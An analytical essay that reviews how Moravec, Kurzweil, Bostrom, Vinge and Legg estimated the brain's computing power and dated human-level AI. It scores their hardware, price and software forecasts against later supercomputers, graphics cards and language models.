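Moravec began with vision. The optic nerve has a million fibres, so he treated what the eye sees as a picture of a million points, renewed ten times a second. The visual cortex is about a thousand times as thick as the layer of cells that performs one simple operation, such as picking out edges, so he counted a thousand operations on each picture, or 10,000 a second. A carefully written PDP-10 program needed 160 seconds for one of these operations, which made the computer 1.6 million times too slow. He then allowed for programs that skip parts of the picture, which reduced his estimate for vision alone to 100,000 PDP-10s.

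His second estimate came from information theory. Forty billion neurons, each firing or silent and able to switch a thousand times a second, can produce $4 \times 10^{13}$ bits of change per second. The PDP-10 could produce at most $10^7$. He called the ratio "about a million". This measure is much weaker than the comparison with vision, because it counts how unpredictably a device can change, whether or not the changes are useful. Moravec calculated that the PDP-10's components could have produced $10^{12}$ bits per second if engineers had rewired them for each task, only 40 times less than the brain.

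Moravec expected the gap to close within ten years for a million dollars. The price of a transistor had been falling tenfold every five years. He thought microprocessors were about to reach a mass market, which would cut the price a hundredfold in the next five years and tenfold in the five after that. He estimated that $1,000 already bought a microcomputer somewhat less powerful than a PDP-10.

Moravec's price forecast was wrong by a factor of about ten thousand. By his later figures, a typical workstation of the mid-1980s gave 1 MIPS for $10,000, so a million dollars bought about a hundred PDP-10 equivalents instead of a million. A workstation includes a screen and a disk that a rack of bare processors could do without, but that can't explain so large a gap. In 2004 Virginia Tech linked 1,100 Macintosh computers into a machine that did $10^{13}$ operations per second for about six million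 dollars, or $600,000 for $10^{12}$. The hardware that Moravec had expected in about 1986 therefore reached his price some seventeen years late, so the forecast failed on hardware before anyone could test whether the programs would be ready.

In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec (1978) supposed in one sentence that software development "keeps pace" with hardware, since big computers are a great help in programming, and that machines able to think as well as people would begin to appear in ten years. He therefore allowed no extra time for software to catch up with hardware.

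Moravec thought intelligence couldn't be all that hard to construct, because octopuses, birds and mammals had evolved it largely independently. He compared AI to flight, where inventors with weak engines struggled over wing design, while those with strong engines could improve a bad aeroplane by flying it. He had also seen slow computers hold back his own work. To find out whether a change to the cart's program had helped, he often had to process tens of pictures, which took hours. Many promising ideas would have made the program ten or a hundred times slower, so he couldn't reasonably try them.

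### McCarthy's reply

McCarthy read the 1976 essay within weeks. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*, McCarthy (1976) wrote that present computers, if programmed well enough, could achieve human-level intelligence and perhaps human-level vision. He also saw no guarantee that the field's current ideas would be adequate "with even a billion times the present processing power", a thousand times more than Moravec asked for. Yet he granted that the shortest path to AI might well include Moravec's millionfold increase. Their disagreement was narrower than the usual retelling suggests and concerned whether that increase would be enough.

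A billion PDP-10s would perform $10^{15}$ operations per second, which IBM's Roadrunner supercomputer reached in 2008. Nothing like human-level AI appeared that year, which fits McCarthy's doubt, although nobody tried to build it on Roadrunner. His other claim, that a 1976 machine was already powerful enough for human-level AI, remains unproven, and it's hard to see how anyone could refute it.

McCarthy also proposed a test of Moravec's claim that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were known and merely needed faster machines. He called the claim "simply false" and pointed out that if it were true of vision, Moravec could demonstrate it in slow motion. By the figures in Moravec's essay, full processing of a million-point picture would take about 160,000 seconds, or 44 hours, on a PDP-10 and about nine hours on the newer KL-10 model. Moravec had already used several times that much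 computer time on his research.

This argument is a good one for running a vision program, but later programs show that it fails for training one. AlexNet, the image-recognition program of 2012, uses about 1.4 billion operations to classify a picture. A 1-MIPS computer with enough memory could do that in around 25 minutes, so slow-motion vision was possible in principle. But training AlexNet took about $5 \times 10^{17}$ operations, which would have taken the same computer about 16,000 years. Moravec did not have a solution that only needed a faster machine, as McCarthy pointed out, but he was right that people needed much faster machines to find one. His estimate, however, covered only the computing power needed to run the finished program.

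### The 2010 date

People often say that Moravec predicted human-level AI for 2010. AGIRecord's *Hans Moravec*, for example, lists this as his 1988 forecast and marks it as failed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, later cited the same date to argue against forecasts based on computing power.

In *Mind Children*, Moravec (1988) calculated when computers would reach the ten trillion operations per second that he thought a humanlike machine needed. If prices kept falling at the same rate, a $10 million supercomputer would reach that speed before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer would by 2030. The 2010 date was for hardware, which he didn't expect AI researchers to get. By the mid-1980s he had stopped believing in a supercomputer for AI research, and he argued that progress depended on the machines most researchers could afford.

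The book is vaguer about the abilities themselves. It puts "human equivalence" forty years away, in 2028, and readers disagree about whether this means a thinking machine or only a computer that is fast enough. Elsewhere Moravec described a robot with perception and movement about as good as people's, and far better reasoning, that would work alongside them in half a century, which points to 2038. His 1999 *Scientific American* article, *Rise of the Robots*, gave 2040 for a freely moving machine with a person's intellectual capabilities. By then he was allowing at least ten years for software to catch up with cheap hardware, whereas in 1978 he had allowed none.

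(His memory of the book was a little off too. In 2004 he described its forecast as a $10,000 computer by about 2020 or 2030.)

### From a retina to a brain

The fullest version of the hardware estimate comes from Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*. He chose the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because biologists understood it well and because robot vision programs did a similar job. Each of the million fibres leaving the retina reports an edge or a movement in one patch of the image, and the retina handles about ten images a second. A robot vision program needed about 100 instructions for one such detection. Matching a retina therefore takes

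$$10^6 \times 100 \times 10 = 10^9 \text{ instructions per second}$$

which is 1,000 MIPS. He took the brain to be 100,000 times as large as the retina, so

$$10^9 \times 10^5 = 10^{14} \text{ instructions per second}$$

or 100 million MIPS.

Moravec's estimate allows each neuron about 1,000 instructions per second, which he admitted was probably too few to simulate a real one. He was estimating the computation needed by very efficient programs that do the same job as whole groups of neurons. He could count the instructions for edge detection because people had written such programs, but nobody had written them for the rest of the brain. He assumed that memory, language and planning would need as little computation per cubic centimetre as edge detection.

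His factor of 100,000 rests on too small an estimate of the retina's area. He described the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick, which puts its volume below 0.05 cubic centimetres. The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is more than 30,000 times as large, and he rounded this up to 100,000. But anatomists measure the human retina at about eleven square centimetres, which lowers the ratio to a few thousand. With that ratio, the same method gives a requirement of several trillion operations per second, below his 1988 figure.

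In *Mind Children*, Moravec had used the same retina but scaled it up by the number of neurons, which gave $10^{13}$. He switched to volume because he reasoned that evolution can build either one large neuron or two small ones with the same material and energy. It should therefore maximize computation per unit of volume, while the work done by a single neuron varies with its size and connections. Neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, so the switch raised the requirement tenfold. Moravec conceded that the retina might be atypical in either direction. Because it has to be thin and transparent, evolution might have packed it more densely than other tissue or might have been kept from finding a better design.

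The neuroscientist Anders Sandberg objected to the switch in the *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998). He estimated that the brain has $10^{11}$ to $10^{12}$ neurons, only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many as the retina's $10^8$. He mistakenly concluded that Moravec's requirement might be ten or a hundred times too small. A smaller ratio lowers the requirement, so by neuron count $10^8$ MIPS would be ten to a hundred times too large.

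Sandberg also offered an estimate that did come out higher. He divided the 30 billion cells of the cortex into columns of about a hundred neurons, each representing one unit of thought, and took the number of columns to be roughly $10^8$. If each column connects to 1% of the others, there are $10^{14}$ links. With a hundred signals per second on each link and one instruction per signal, the total is $10^{16}$ instructions per second, or $10^{10}$ MIPS. Thirty billion divided by a hundred is $3 \times 10^8$, however, and using that figure makes the total nine times larger, because the number of links grows with the square of the number of columns. Moravec rejected the whole approach, arguing that counting switching events measures brain activity, while what matters is the final computation, "not the fuss in doing it".

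The hundredfold gap between $10^8$ and $10^{10}$ MIPS makes only a modest difference to the forecast date. If computing per dollar doubles every year, as Moravec thought it was doing in the late 1990s, the higher requirement delays the hardware by under seven years. If computing per dollar grows by 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, the delay is ten years. Later reviews cover an even wider range of estimates of the brain's computing power.

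Moravec thought that chess supported his estimate of the brain's computing power. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, used special chips to examine 200 million positions a second. Ordinary chess programs used about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue's chess performance was equivalent to about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess.

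That fraction is plausible, but so are many others. If the brain's computing power were $10^{10}$ MIPS, Kasparov would have been using one part in 3,000 of it, and nothing known about chess players rules that out. Moravec himself rated people's ability at general calculation below a millionth of a MIPS, which is less than one part in $10^{14}$ of his figure for the brain. Because the fraction can vary that much between tasks, a computer matching human performance at one task can't confirm an estimate for the whole brain. The figure of 16,000 instructions also depends on the chess programs of the time, and later programs needed far less computing for the same strength of play.

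### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

AI progressed slowly from 1960 to 1990 even though computers in general improved about a hundred thousandfold, which seems to count against Moravec's view that AI needed computing power. He answered that AI researchers didn't get the improvement, and that their programs ran at around 1 MIPS for the whole thirty years.

In *Power and Presence*, Moravec (1998) argued that the computing power behind any one program stayed about the same from the mid-1960s to 1990 because researchers used the falling price of computing to save money or to equip more people. In the mid-1960s, with generous defence funding after the launch of Sputnik, laboratories used machines that cost about $10 million. Funding declined in the 1970s, and they used machines costing $1 million. By the early 1980s there were many more research groups, and they bought minicomputers for $100,000. Later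 in the decade individual researchers got their own $10,000 workstations, which they liked because they no longer had to share. By 1990 a personal computer with 1 MIPS cost $1,000.

Someone in 1960 who foresaw the hundred-thousandfold improvement but assumed budgets would stay steady would have expected a typical AI program of 1990 to run at about 100,000 MIPS instead of 1 MIPS.

After 1990 there was no reason to buy anything cheaper, so the power available to AI programs began to rise with the power of computers, to 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998. Moravec pointed out that programs then began to read print, recognise continuous speech and steer cars along roads. In 1996 a theorem prover called EQP settled a conjecture in algebra that had been open for sixty years. It ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer, so a 1-MIPS machine would have taken nearly five years. Moravec also gave an example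 of the slow-motion demonstration that McCarthy had asked for. Some vision programs could find objects in a cluttered bin in about an hour at 10 MIPS. He inferred that 10,000 MIPS would let a robot do it at a useful speed.

Chess was his main exception, because computer companies lent chess programmers their biggest machines for the publicity. Chess programs improved steadily from hopeless play in the 1950s to the world championship, and Moravec thought this showed what other fields could have done with the same help. The example is some evidence for his view, but chess was also unusually well suited to fast, repetitive search, so it may have gained more from extra speed than translation or common-sense reasoning would have.

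### Hanson's objections

The economist Robin Hanson found Moravec's argument hopeful but not defended well enough. He asked whose computer drove progress. If it was the typical researcher's, he argued, the field could speed up progress by firing most researchers and giving supercomputers to the rest. If it was the most powerful machine available to anyone in AI, Moravec needed to provide evidence of what that machine was between 1960 and 1990. Hanson thought that AI researchers had used the Connection Machine, a computer with thousands of small processors, before 1990.

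Moravec replied that they had, with little benefit. In 1992 he had spent part of the year trying half a dozen ways to fit a robot program onto a computer with 4,096 processors. He never got more than about 40 MIPS out of it, compared with 20 from his desktop workstation, because the processors communicated too slowly. He agreed that confiscating the computers of 99% of AI sites would give the remaining 1% a hundredfold increase in computing power, or about a seven-year lead, but he thought the political fallout would cut the field's funding by 90%. Hanson answered that, by Moravec's logic, giving even a tenth of the money to a hundredth of the researchers ought to increase progress, and asked whether he endorsed that.

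Ten days after his first reply, Moravec proposed a small model. He assumed that a researcher and a 100-MIPS workstation with support each cost $100,000 a year, that full AI needs $10^8$ MIPS on one researcher's machine, and that the price of computing halves every year. In the model, the field has a thousand researchers and can dismiss some of them and give their computers to the rest.

| Researchers | Computing per researcher, compared with the start | Full AI possible in year |
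|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 20 |
| 500 | 2 | 19 |
| 125 | 8 | 17 |
| 10 | 100 | 14 |

Each doubling of a researcher's computing saves one year, so a hundredfold increase saves between six and seven. (Moravec passes on the dismissed researchers' computers but not their salaries. Spending the salaries on computers as well would bring the last three dates forward by up to another year.)

The model leaves out how researchers find the programs. The years in the table hold only if ten people can make in fourteen years all the discoveries that a thousand would make in twenty, and Moravec didn't believe they could. He thought AI would take a great deal of trial and error and that many contributions depend on luck, and "luck depends on having enough lottery tickets". He considered the amount of trial and error manageable, because evolution had reached human intelligence within about $10^{18}$ survival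 experiments and engineers had already made much of the same progress. Hanson pointed out that a complete model would include the number of trials needed, the cost of each, and how the rate of success depends on people and machines. He added that if having many researchers work at the same time had no disadvantage, the best plan would be to stop all research immediately and hire millions of researchers on the day the hardware became cheap enough.

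When Hanson pressed him, Moravec estimated that the work would take about a thousand researchers twenty years. He had assumed that they would finish just as the hardware arrived, though nothing in the model implies that the two would coincide.

Hanson also objected to Moravec's choice of fields. Progress in chess, image analysis, speech and handwriting had tracked the speed of computers, but many AI researchers had avoided these fields because they seemed to need so much computing. Those researchers had chosen problems that they thought were limited by how much a program knows, and Hanson saw no particular reason for progress on knowledge to follow processor speed. Moravec said that the founders of AI had made "a giant mistake" in trying to skim intelligence off the conscious surface of thought. He said most thought was unconscious and needed trillions of operations a second and trillions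 of bytes of accumulated knowledge. Hanson asked whether gathering all that knowledge might then have its own timetable. Moravec allowed that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly received enormous computing power, but held that computing limited the pace of progress for the time being. He hoped a large robot industry would collect the data.

Both were partly right. Large language models do need trillions of bytes of knowledge, and processor speed alone didn't supply it. But hardly anyone had to write it down for this purpose, as Lenat's staff had tried to do for Cyc. It came from text that people had put on the internet for other reasons, while commercial robots contributed almost nothing. Turning that text into a working program took a great deal of computing.

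### What a thousand dollars bought

Moravec's later price forecasts were much more accurate than his 1976 forecast. The table gives his figures up to 2004, followed by two NVIDIA graphics cards, with their launch prices and rated speeds for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic.

| Year | Machine | Price | Operations per second | Operations per second for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Low-end personal computer | $1,000 | $10^6$ | $10^6$ |
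| 1997 | Personal computer | A few thousand dollars | $10^8$ | About $3 \times 10^7$ |
| 2004 | Virginia Tech cluster | $6 million | $10^{13}$ | $1.7 \times 10^9$ |
| 2017 | GeForce GTX 1080 Ti | $699 | $1.1 \times 10^{13}$ | $1.6 \times 10^{13}$ |
| 2025 | GeForce RTX 5080 | $999 | $5.6 \times 10^{13}$ | $5.6 \times 10^{13}$ |

The 1988 forecast that a $10 million machine would perform $10^{13}$ operations per second before 2010 came true years early. The forecast that $1,000 would buy the same speed by 2030 came true in about 2017. The 2025 graphics card reaches half of the larger 1998 requirement, $10^{14}$, in 32-bit arithmetic and exceeds it in the 16-bit matrix arithmetic that neural networks use. The card also needs a computer to run in, but $1,000 in 1998 is worth about $2,000 now, which covers both. Gwern (2026), in *30 Questions for Hans Moravec*, calls the hardware forecast "remarkably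 accurate", which seems fair.

The growth was much less even than Moravec expected. In 1998 he thought performance was doubling every twelve months and might speed up. From the 1997 level, yearly doubling would have reached $10^{14}$ by 2019, while doubling every eighteen months gets there in about 2030. The table implies a doubling about every sixteen months from 1997 to 2025, but much of that growth came from a change in the kind of chip. Epoch AI found that among graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021, operations per second per dollar doubled only every two and a half years. Between the two cards in the table, 32-bit speed per dollar grew by a factor of only three and a half in eight years. The comparison across rows is rough, because the cards' figures are theoretical peaks and the earlier ones come from benchmarks.

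Moravec's forecast would be failing if judged by the general-purpose computers he assumed. A desktop processor with sixteen cores, each completing three instructions in each of five billion cycles a second, does about 240,000 MIPS, some 400 times less than the forecast required. Dan Clemmensen, a systems architect who also commented on the 1998 paper, had questioned the assumption and suggested adding cheap reprogrammable chips to an ordinary computer. Moravec replied that the advantage of special hardware was often fleeting. He mentioned the graphics chips then appearing in personal computers as a case where it did help, though not for AI.

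### Requirement, spending and software

Moravec's estimates of the computing power required are harder to check than his forecasts of its price, because the requirement depends on which ability is being matched. His figures hold up for conversation. LLaMa-3.1-405B, which can pass for human, needs roughly $10^{13}$ operations per second at a conversational pace, which equals his 1988 estimate and is a tenth of his 1998 one. But Moravec was estimating the requirement for a machine that could also see, walk and use its hands like a person, and until somebody builds one, there is no upper limit on that requirement to compare with his figures.

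All of Moravec's estimates were of the computing power needed to run an AI, and they left out training. One of the questions on Gwern's page, suggested by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, is about this omission, since developers now spend enormous amounts on training a model so that it is cheap to use. Moravec did anticipate the distinction in 1998, when he wrote that big computers at the factory, perhaps with a thousand times the power of a robot's own, would process large training sets, and that manufacturers would copy the results into many robots. This passing remark was a better guide to the 2020s than the estimate he became known for, though he never turned it into a figure. If the robot's computer ran at $10^{14}$ operations per second, the factory's would run at $10^{17}$ and perform about $3 \times 10^{24}$ operations in a year. Training GPT-3 took about $10^{23}$ operations, and training GPT-4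 took about $2 \times 10^{25}$ by Epoch AI's estimate.

Moravec was wrong about spending twice, first by being too optimistic and then by being too pessimistic. In the 1970s he hoped for an Apollo-scale project, which nobody funded. By 1998 he thought that nobody would use a $20 million supercomputer to develop "one ersatz-human" when people were so cheap, and that AI would make economic sense only when a brain's worth of computing cost about $1,000. But if a factory can copy a trained program into millions of machines, the program doesn't have to cost less to develop than one person's wages. Companies eventually acted on this. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million.

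The length of the software delay depends on which hardware date we count from. The Virginia Tech cluster of 2004 had the $10^{13}$ operations per second that *Mind Children* gave as the requirement, and GPT-4, the first model to do well in conversation tests, came out nineteen years later, in 2023. If we count from when $1,000 bought the same computing power, the delay was about six years. Cards met the 1998 requirement at $1,000 only around 2025, so by that measure the software came before the hardware. A lack of ideas doesn't explain all of the nineteen years either, because the Virginia Tech cluster, like the supercomputers of 2000, was far too slow to train a large language model.

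Moravec also expected a different kind of program from the one that succeeded. He told Sandberg in 1998 that more specialised ways of organising control and learning seemed much superior to neural networks for robots. Huxiu reports that he pictured advanced AI as a set of modules that people would design for particular skills, and that he didn't take neural networks seriously even when Geoffrey Hinton was developing them down the corridor at Carnegie Mellon in the 1980s. He now admits that their success surprised him. This mistake didn't affect his hardware dates, which he had derived from the retina and from prices, but it did affect his reasons for thinking that intelligence would follow.

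Moravec forecast a humanlike robot for 2040, which is fourteen years away. He predicted that robots in 2010 would have roughly the mind of a lizard and be able to vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the garbage. Vacuuming robots were on sale by then, but he said in a 2026 interview that the one he owns now is the first to do the job as he had expected in the 1980s.

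## Kurzweil, Bostrom and others who dated hardware and software separately

By the late 1990s Moravec was allowing at least ten years for software to catch up with cheap hardware. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor of reading machines for blind people and of speech-recognition programs, allowed about as long. But he and the philosopher Nick Bostrom each gave hardware and software separate dates and explained the gap, so the two parts of their forecasts can be checked independently.

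### Kurzweil's two dates

Kurzweil (2001), in *Turing’s Prophecy*, the text of a talk from 1995, took the brain to have 100 billion neurons with an average of 1,000 connections each. He supposed that every connection does 200 calculations a second:

$$10^{11} \times 10^{3} \times 200 = 2 \times 10^{16} \text{ calculations per second}$$

Kurzweil's estimate of the human brain's computing power is 200 times Moravec's 1998 figure. He expected a standard personal computer to reach that level by 2020. He expected machines to reach human intelligence by about 2030, once a large project had finished scanning the wiring of a human brain.

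Kurzweil's dates hardly changed afterwards. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he gave 2019 for a $1,000 computer with the brain's power and 2029 for human-level software. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) used a rounder figure of $10^{16}$ for the brain and expected supercomputers to have enough power by 2010 and personal computers by 2020. He expected "effective software models of human intelligence" by the mid-2020s and a machine that could pass the Turing test by the end of that decade. In 2013 he told O'Keefe, in *Can we reverse-engineer the brain?*, that he had "consistently said 2029".

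The hardware dates assume that growth itself speeds up. Kurzweil, in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, plotted 49 calculators and computers of the twentieth century. He found that speed per dollar had doubled every three years before 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by about 2000. He fitted a formula to the data, in which $P$ is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys in year $Y$:

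$$P = 10^{\,6 \times 3.4^{(Y-1900)/100} \,-\, 11}$$

The formula gives $2.5 \times 10^{9}$ for 2000 and $5 \times 10^{16}$ for 2025. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the $999 graphics card of 2025 is about 900 times slower than the formula predicts, and growth had slowed instead of speeding up.

Kurzweil expected calculations for neural networks to be at least 100 times cheaper than ordinary ones, because special chips could do them less precisely. Chip makers have since built chips that do this. NVIDIA's highest figure for the same card, which uses 4-bit numbers and skips zeros, is $1.8 \times 10^{15}$ operations per second, about 30 times its 32-bit speed. That is still less than a fifth of the $10^{16}$ he expected for $1,000 by 2020. If price-performance keeps growing at the 49% a year that Epoch AI has measured since 2023, $1,000 will buy $10^{16}$ ordinary operations per second in about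 2038.

His date for supercomputers was much more accurate. The fastest machine of 2010 ran at $2.6 \times 10^{15}$ operations per second, and Japan's K computer passed $10^{16}$ a year later.

Kurzweil also argued that even if his estimate of the brain's computing power were wrong by orders of magnitude, the dates would shift by only a few years. That was true at the yearly doubling he expected, but at the slower pace of graphics processors between 2006 and 2021, each order of magnitude of error shifts the dates by more than eight years.

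### Software from brain scans

Kurzweil expected the software about ten years after the hardware, for two reasons. In Scientific American's *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008), he wrote that processing power was necessary but not sufficient, and that researchers would eventually get the software by copying the human brain, which would take time. The other reason, as the deep-learning researcher Dettmers (2015) explains it, is that people can only develop such software once they have fast computers. Dettmers thinks this happened in deep learning, where researchers had solid ideas in the 1990s but had to wait for graphics processors.

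Kurzweil expected the copying to begin with a frozen brain, which researchers would cut into thin slices to record every neuron and connection. Better scanners would later do the same for living brains. By about 2030, billions of robots the size of blood cells would travel through the capillaries and record the details from close up. Researchers would take one region at a time, work out what it computes, and write an efficient program that does the same, without having to reproduce each connection. His best example was a program by Lloyd Watts that modelled part of the auditory system and could locate and identify sounds in real time.

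Kurzweil had a fairly good argument that the brain's design would be small enough to copy. The human genome contains about a billion bytes, most of them redundant, so the brain's initial plan, before experience adds to it, must fit into roughly a hundred million bytes, about the size of Microsoft Word at the time.

Kurzweil's argument about timing is weaker. In 2005 he wrote that the resolution of brain scanning was doubling every year, that researchers had models of a couple of dozen of the brain's several hundred regions, and that within two decades they would understand all the regions in detail. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a reconstruction of the book's argument, points out that he never measured software progress in years or compared it with hardware progress. Software could develop quickly and still not be ready on time. Doubling the data about a brain also doesn't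 double our understanding of it.

The two decades ended in 2025, and this part of the forecast failed. In 2024 neuroscientists published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. Nobody has such a diagram for the human brain, let alone a detailed account of what each region does.

Building a language model, by contrast, requires no measurements of a brain, although the idea of an artificial neuron came from biology in the 1940s. A developer starts with a network of random numbers and has it predict the next word in a text. An algorithm called backpropagation then calculates how much each number contributed to the error and adjusts it slightly. After trillions of words, the network can write and hold a conversation. Kurzweil's point about the genome applies surprisingly well here, since the training program is short and nearly all of the model's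 knowledge comes from its training text.

In 2001, Kurzweil also described an alternative to copying the brain. Developers would train large neural networks, combined with other methods, to understand language. He expected computers to be able to read on their own by the 2010s, and people could then have them read all the world's literature. That is close to what happened, and the timing was good too, since OpenAI trained its first GPT models on books and web pages in 2018 and 2019. But he called copying the brain the "most compelling" route and based his dates mainly on it.

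Kurzweil's 2029 date for the Turing test hasn't arrived yet. In Jones and Bergen's tests, machines have passed for human in games of five and fifteen minutes. But in 2002 Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a machine would pass by 2029 under rules that give each judge two hours with every candidate, and nobody has held that contest. In his 2008 article, he also predicted machines with the full range of human skills, including physical movement. That is a much harder test, and robots are still far from passing it.

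If the date turns out right, it will be partly because two large errors cancelled out. Kurzweil overestimated how much computing power $1,000 would buy in 2020 by a factor of a few hundred. He also seems to have overestimated how much conversation requires. Running LLaMa-3.1-405B at a conversational pace takes about $10^{13}$ operations per second, a thousandth of his figure for the brain, and $1,000 bought that much in about 2017. Cheap hardware for conversation therefore arrived roughly on schedule, though $1,000 still doesn't buy the computing power he attributed to the brain.

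### Two scores for the same predictions

Kurzweil's 1999 book also contained a long list of predictions for 2009. Armstrong and colleagues split them into 172 statements and had nine volunteers judge them in a random order, counting a prediction as true if it had come true by 2011. The volunteers made 531 judgements:

| Verdict | Share of judgements |
|---|---|
| True | 27% |
| Weakly true | 15% |
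| Weakly false | 14% |
| False | 32% |
| Impossible to classify | 11% |

One group of volunteers rated 42% of Kurzweil's predictions true or weakly true. A second group was harsher and rated 57% false or weakly false, but that exercise was neither blinded nor randomised. Kurzweil's own figures, from reviews he commissioned, were 102 correct out of 108 (94%) and 127 out of 147 (86%).

Armstrong and colleagues find Kurzweil's score of 42% impressive because many of his predictions were quite specific. For example, he predicted that people would harvest the internet's unused computing power to create virtual supercomputers with the capacity of a human brain. They take the contrast between this score and the scores he gave himself as a sign that he doesn't learn well from feedback, and advise paying more attention to his model of exponential trends in computing than to his personal judgement.

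This advice hasn't held up very well. The date for $1,000 hardware came directly from the trend, and it was wrong. The score on the 2009 predictions is also weak evidence about 2029. Most of those predictions were about devices and services ten years ahead, and someone can forecast those well without knowing when a machine will match a person. When Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2020 with the book's predictions for 2019, the volunteers rated more than half of them plainly false.

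### Bostrom's range

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), Bostrom used two estimates of the brain's computing power. The lower one was Moravec's $10^{14}$ operations per second, scaled up from the retina. For the upper one, he assumed that a computer would have to simulate every neuron. He multiplied $10^{11}$ neurons by 5,000 synapses (the connections between neurons), 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal to get $2.5 \times 10^{17}$. He wrote this as $10^{17}$, but his dates fit the unrounded figure.

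The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 did $1.5 \times 10^{12}$ operations per second, so the upper estimate required

$$\log_2 \frac{2.5 \times 10^{17}}{1.5 \times 10^{12}} \approx 17.3 \text{ doublings}$$

Computers would reach Bostrom's higher estimate of the computing power needed in 2015 if that power doubled every 12 months, or in 2024 if it doubled every 18 months. The lower estimate needed only about six doublings, and Bostrom expected computers to reach it between 2004 and 2008. He allowed up to ten more years before AI researchers would get such machines.

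All of this came true. IBM's Blue Gene/L passed $10^{14}$ operations per second in 2005, the American supercomputer Summit passed $10^{17}$ in 2018, and Japan's Fugaku passed $2.5 \times 10^{17}$ in 2020. The extra ten years weren't necessary, because in 2020 Microsoft built OpenAI a machine with 10,000 graphics processors that could do roughly $10^{18}$ low-precision operations per second.

Bostrom did better than Kurzweil on hardware partly because he gave wide ranges and partly because he asked about the best machine anyone would build. In a postscript from 2000, he wrote that the relevant quantity was how much computing $100 million would buy, since designers were gaining speed by using more processors at once. That sum was sensible because developers later spent $100 million or more on a single model. A forecast for a $1,000 computer leaves out the growth in spending.

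For the software he also relied on brain research. His estimate, which he called a "wild guess", was that by 2012 neuroscientists would know enough about the brain's learning rules and initial structure for programmers to use the same principles. Two findings suggested to him that the rules were few and the structure simple. When experimenters rerouted signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing, that part became sensitive to visual features. People who have been blind since early childhood use their visual cortex to read Braille. If one kind of tissue can learn such different jobs, evolution probably didn't have to design each ability separately.

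In Bostrom's estimates, whether the hardware or the neuroscience needed for the software came first depended on how much computing power was required. If $10^{14}$ operations per second were enough, the hardware would arrive four to eight years before the neuroscience. If a computer had to simulate every neuron, the neuroscience would arrive three to twelve years before the hardware.

The 2012 date was wrong, since neuroscientists still can't say what learning algorithm the brain uses. AlexNet, which won an image-recognition contest in 2012, was trained by backpropagation, a method Bostrom had considered and set aside. He wrote that it worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but "doesn't scale well". He also doubted that anyone could supply the detailed corrections it needs, except in certain well-defined, specialised tasks. Predicting the next word is such a task, and any text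 contains the corrections. Hardly anyone in 1998 could have known that a network trained to do this would acquire such general abilities.

Bostrom was right that a general learning method plus enough hardware could work, but wrong about where the method would come from. In his abstract, he promised a case for superhuman AI within the first third of the 21st century. In a 2008 postscript, he explained that he had meant to present only the case in favor, and that he thought superhuman AI was less than 50% likely by 2033, an estimate nobody can score yet.

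### Vinge and Legg

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, popularised the term "technological singularity" for the period after machines overtake people. In a paper for a 1993 NASA symposium, he predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He based this largely on the growth of hardware, and reported that most participants at a 1992 workshop agreed with Moravec that computers would match the brain in ten to forty years (2002 to 2032). He gave no separate date for software, so his forecast has no gap between hardware and software dates to explain. The thirty years ended in 2023 without a superhuman machine, but his later limit of 2030 has not yet passed.

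Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, published his forecast on his blog in 2009 as a single probability distribution for roughly human-level AI. His most likely year was 2025 and his average was 2028, and he gave a 90% chance of it arriving between 2018 and 2036. He thought neuroscientists would soon explain how the brain learns from rewards, but he doubted that they would understand the cortex in time to be useful. He expected machine-learning methods to perform the cortex's functions within about ten years. His forecast about software was the closest of the four forecasters'. In a 2023 interview he still gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028. If GPT-6 Astra counts as human-level AI, the year he considered most likely was wrong by one year.

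| Forecast | Date given | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil: supercomputer with $10^{16}$ operations per second | 2010 | One year late |
| Kurzweil: the same for $1,000 | About 2020 | Failed |
| Kurzweil: detailed understanding of every brain region | About 2025 | Failed |
| Kurzweil: a machine passes the Turing test | 2029 | Passed in short games; two-hour version not due |
| Bostrom: supercomputer with $10^{14}$ | 2004–2008 | Right (2005) |
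| Bostrom: supercomputer with $10^{17}$ | 2015–2024 | Right (2018) |
| Bostrom: enough neuroscience to use the brain's methods | 2012 | Failed |
| Bostrom: superintelligence, less than 50% likely | By 2033 | Not due |
| Vinge: superhuman intelligence | 2005–2030 | Not due |
| Legg: human-level AI | 2028 on average | Not due |

The people who settled on the late 2020s long ago did not reach that date independently. Bostrom took his lower estimate from Moravec, along with the explanation that slow computers had held AI back. Vinge's hardware dates also came from Moravec. Legg has said that Kurzweil's 1999 book persuaded him that computing power and data would grow exponentially for decades, which would make algorithms that could use both more and more valuable. All four relied on the same growth in computing, so their agreement is little more evidence than one or two forecasts would be.

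People also remember these four partly because their dates now look good. A fair test would need forecasts collected without regard to how they turned out.

### From $10^{12}$ to $10^{28}$

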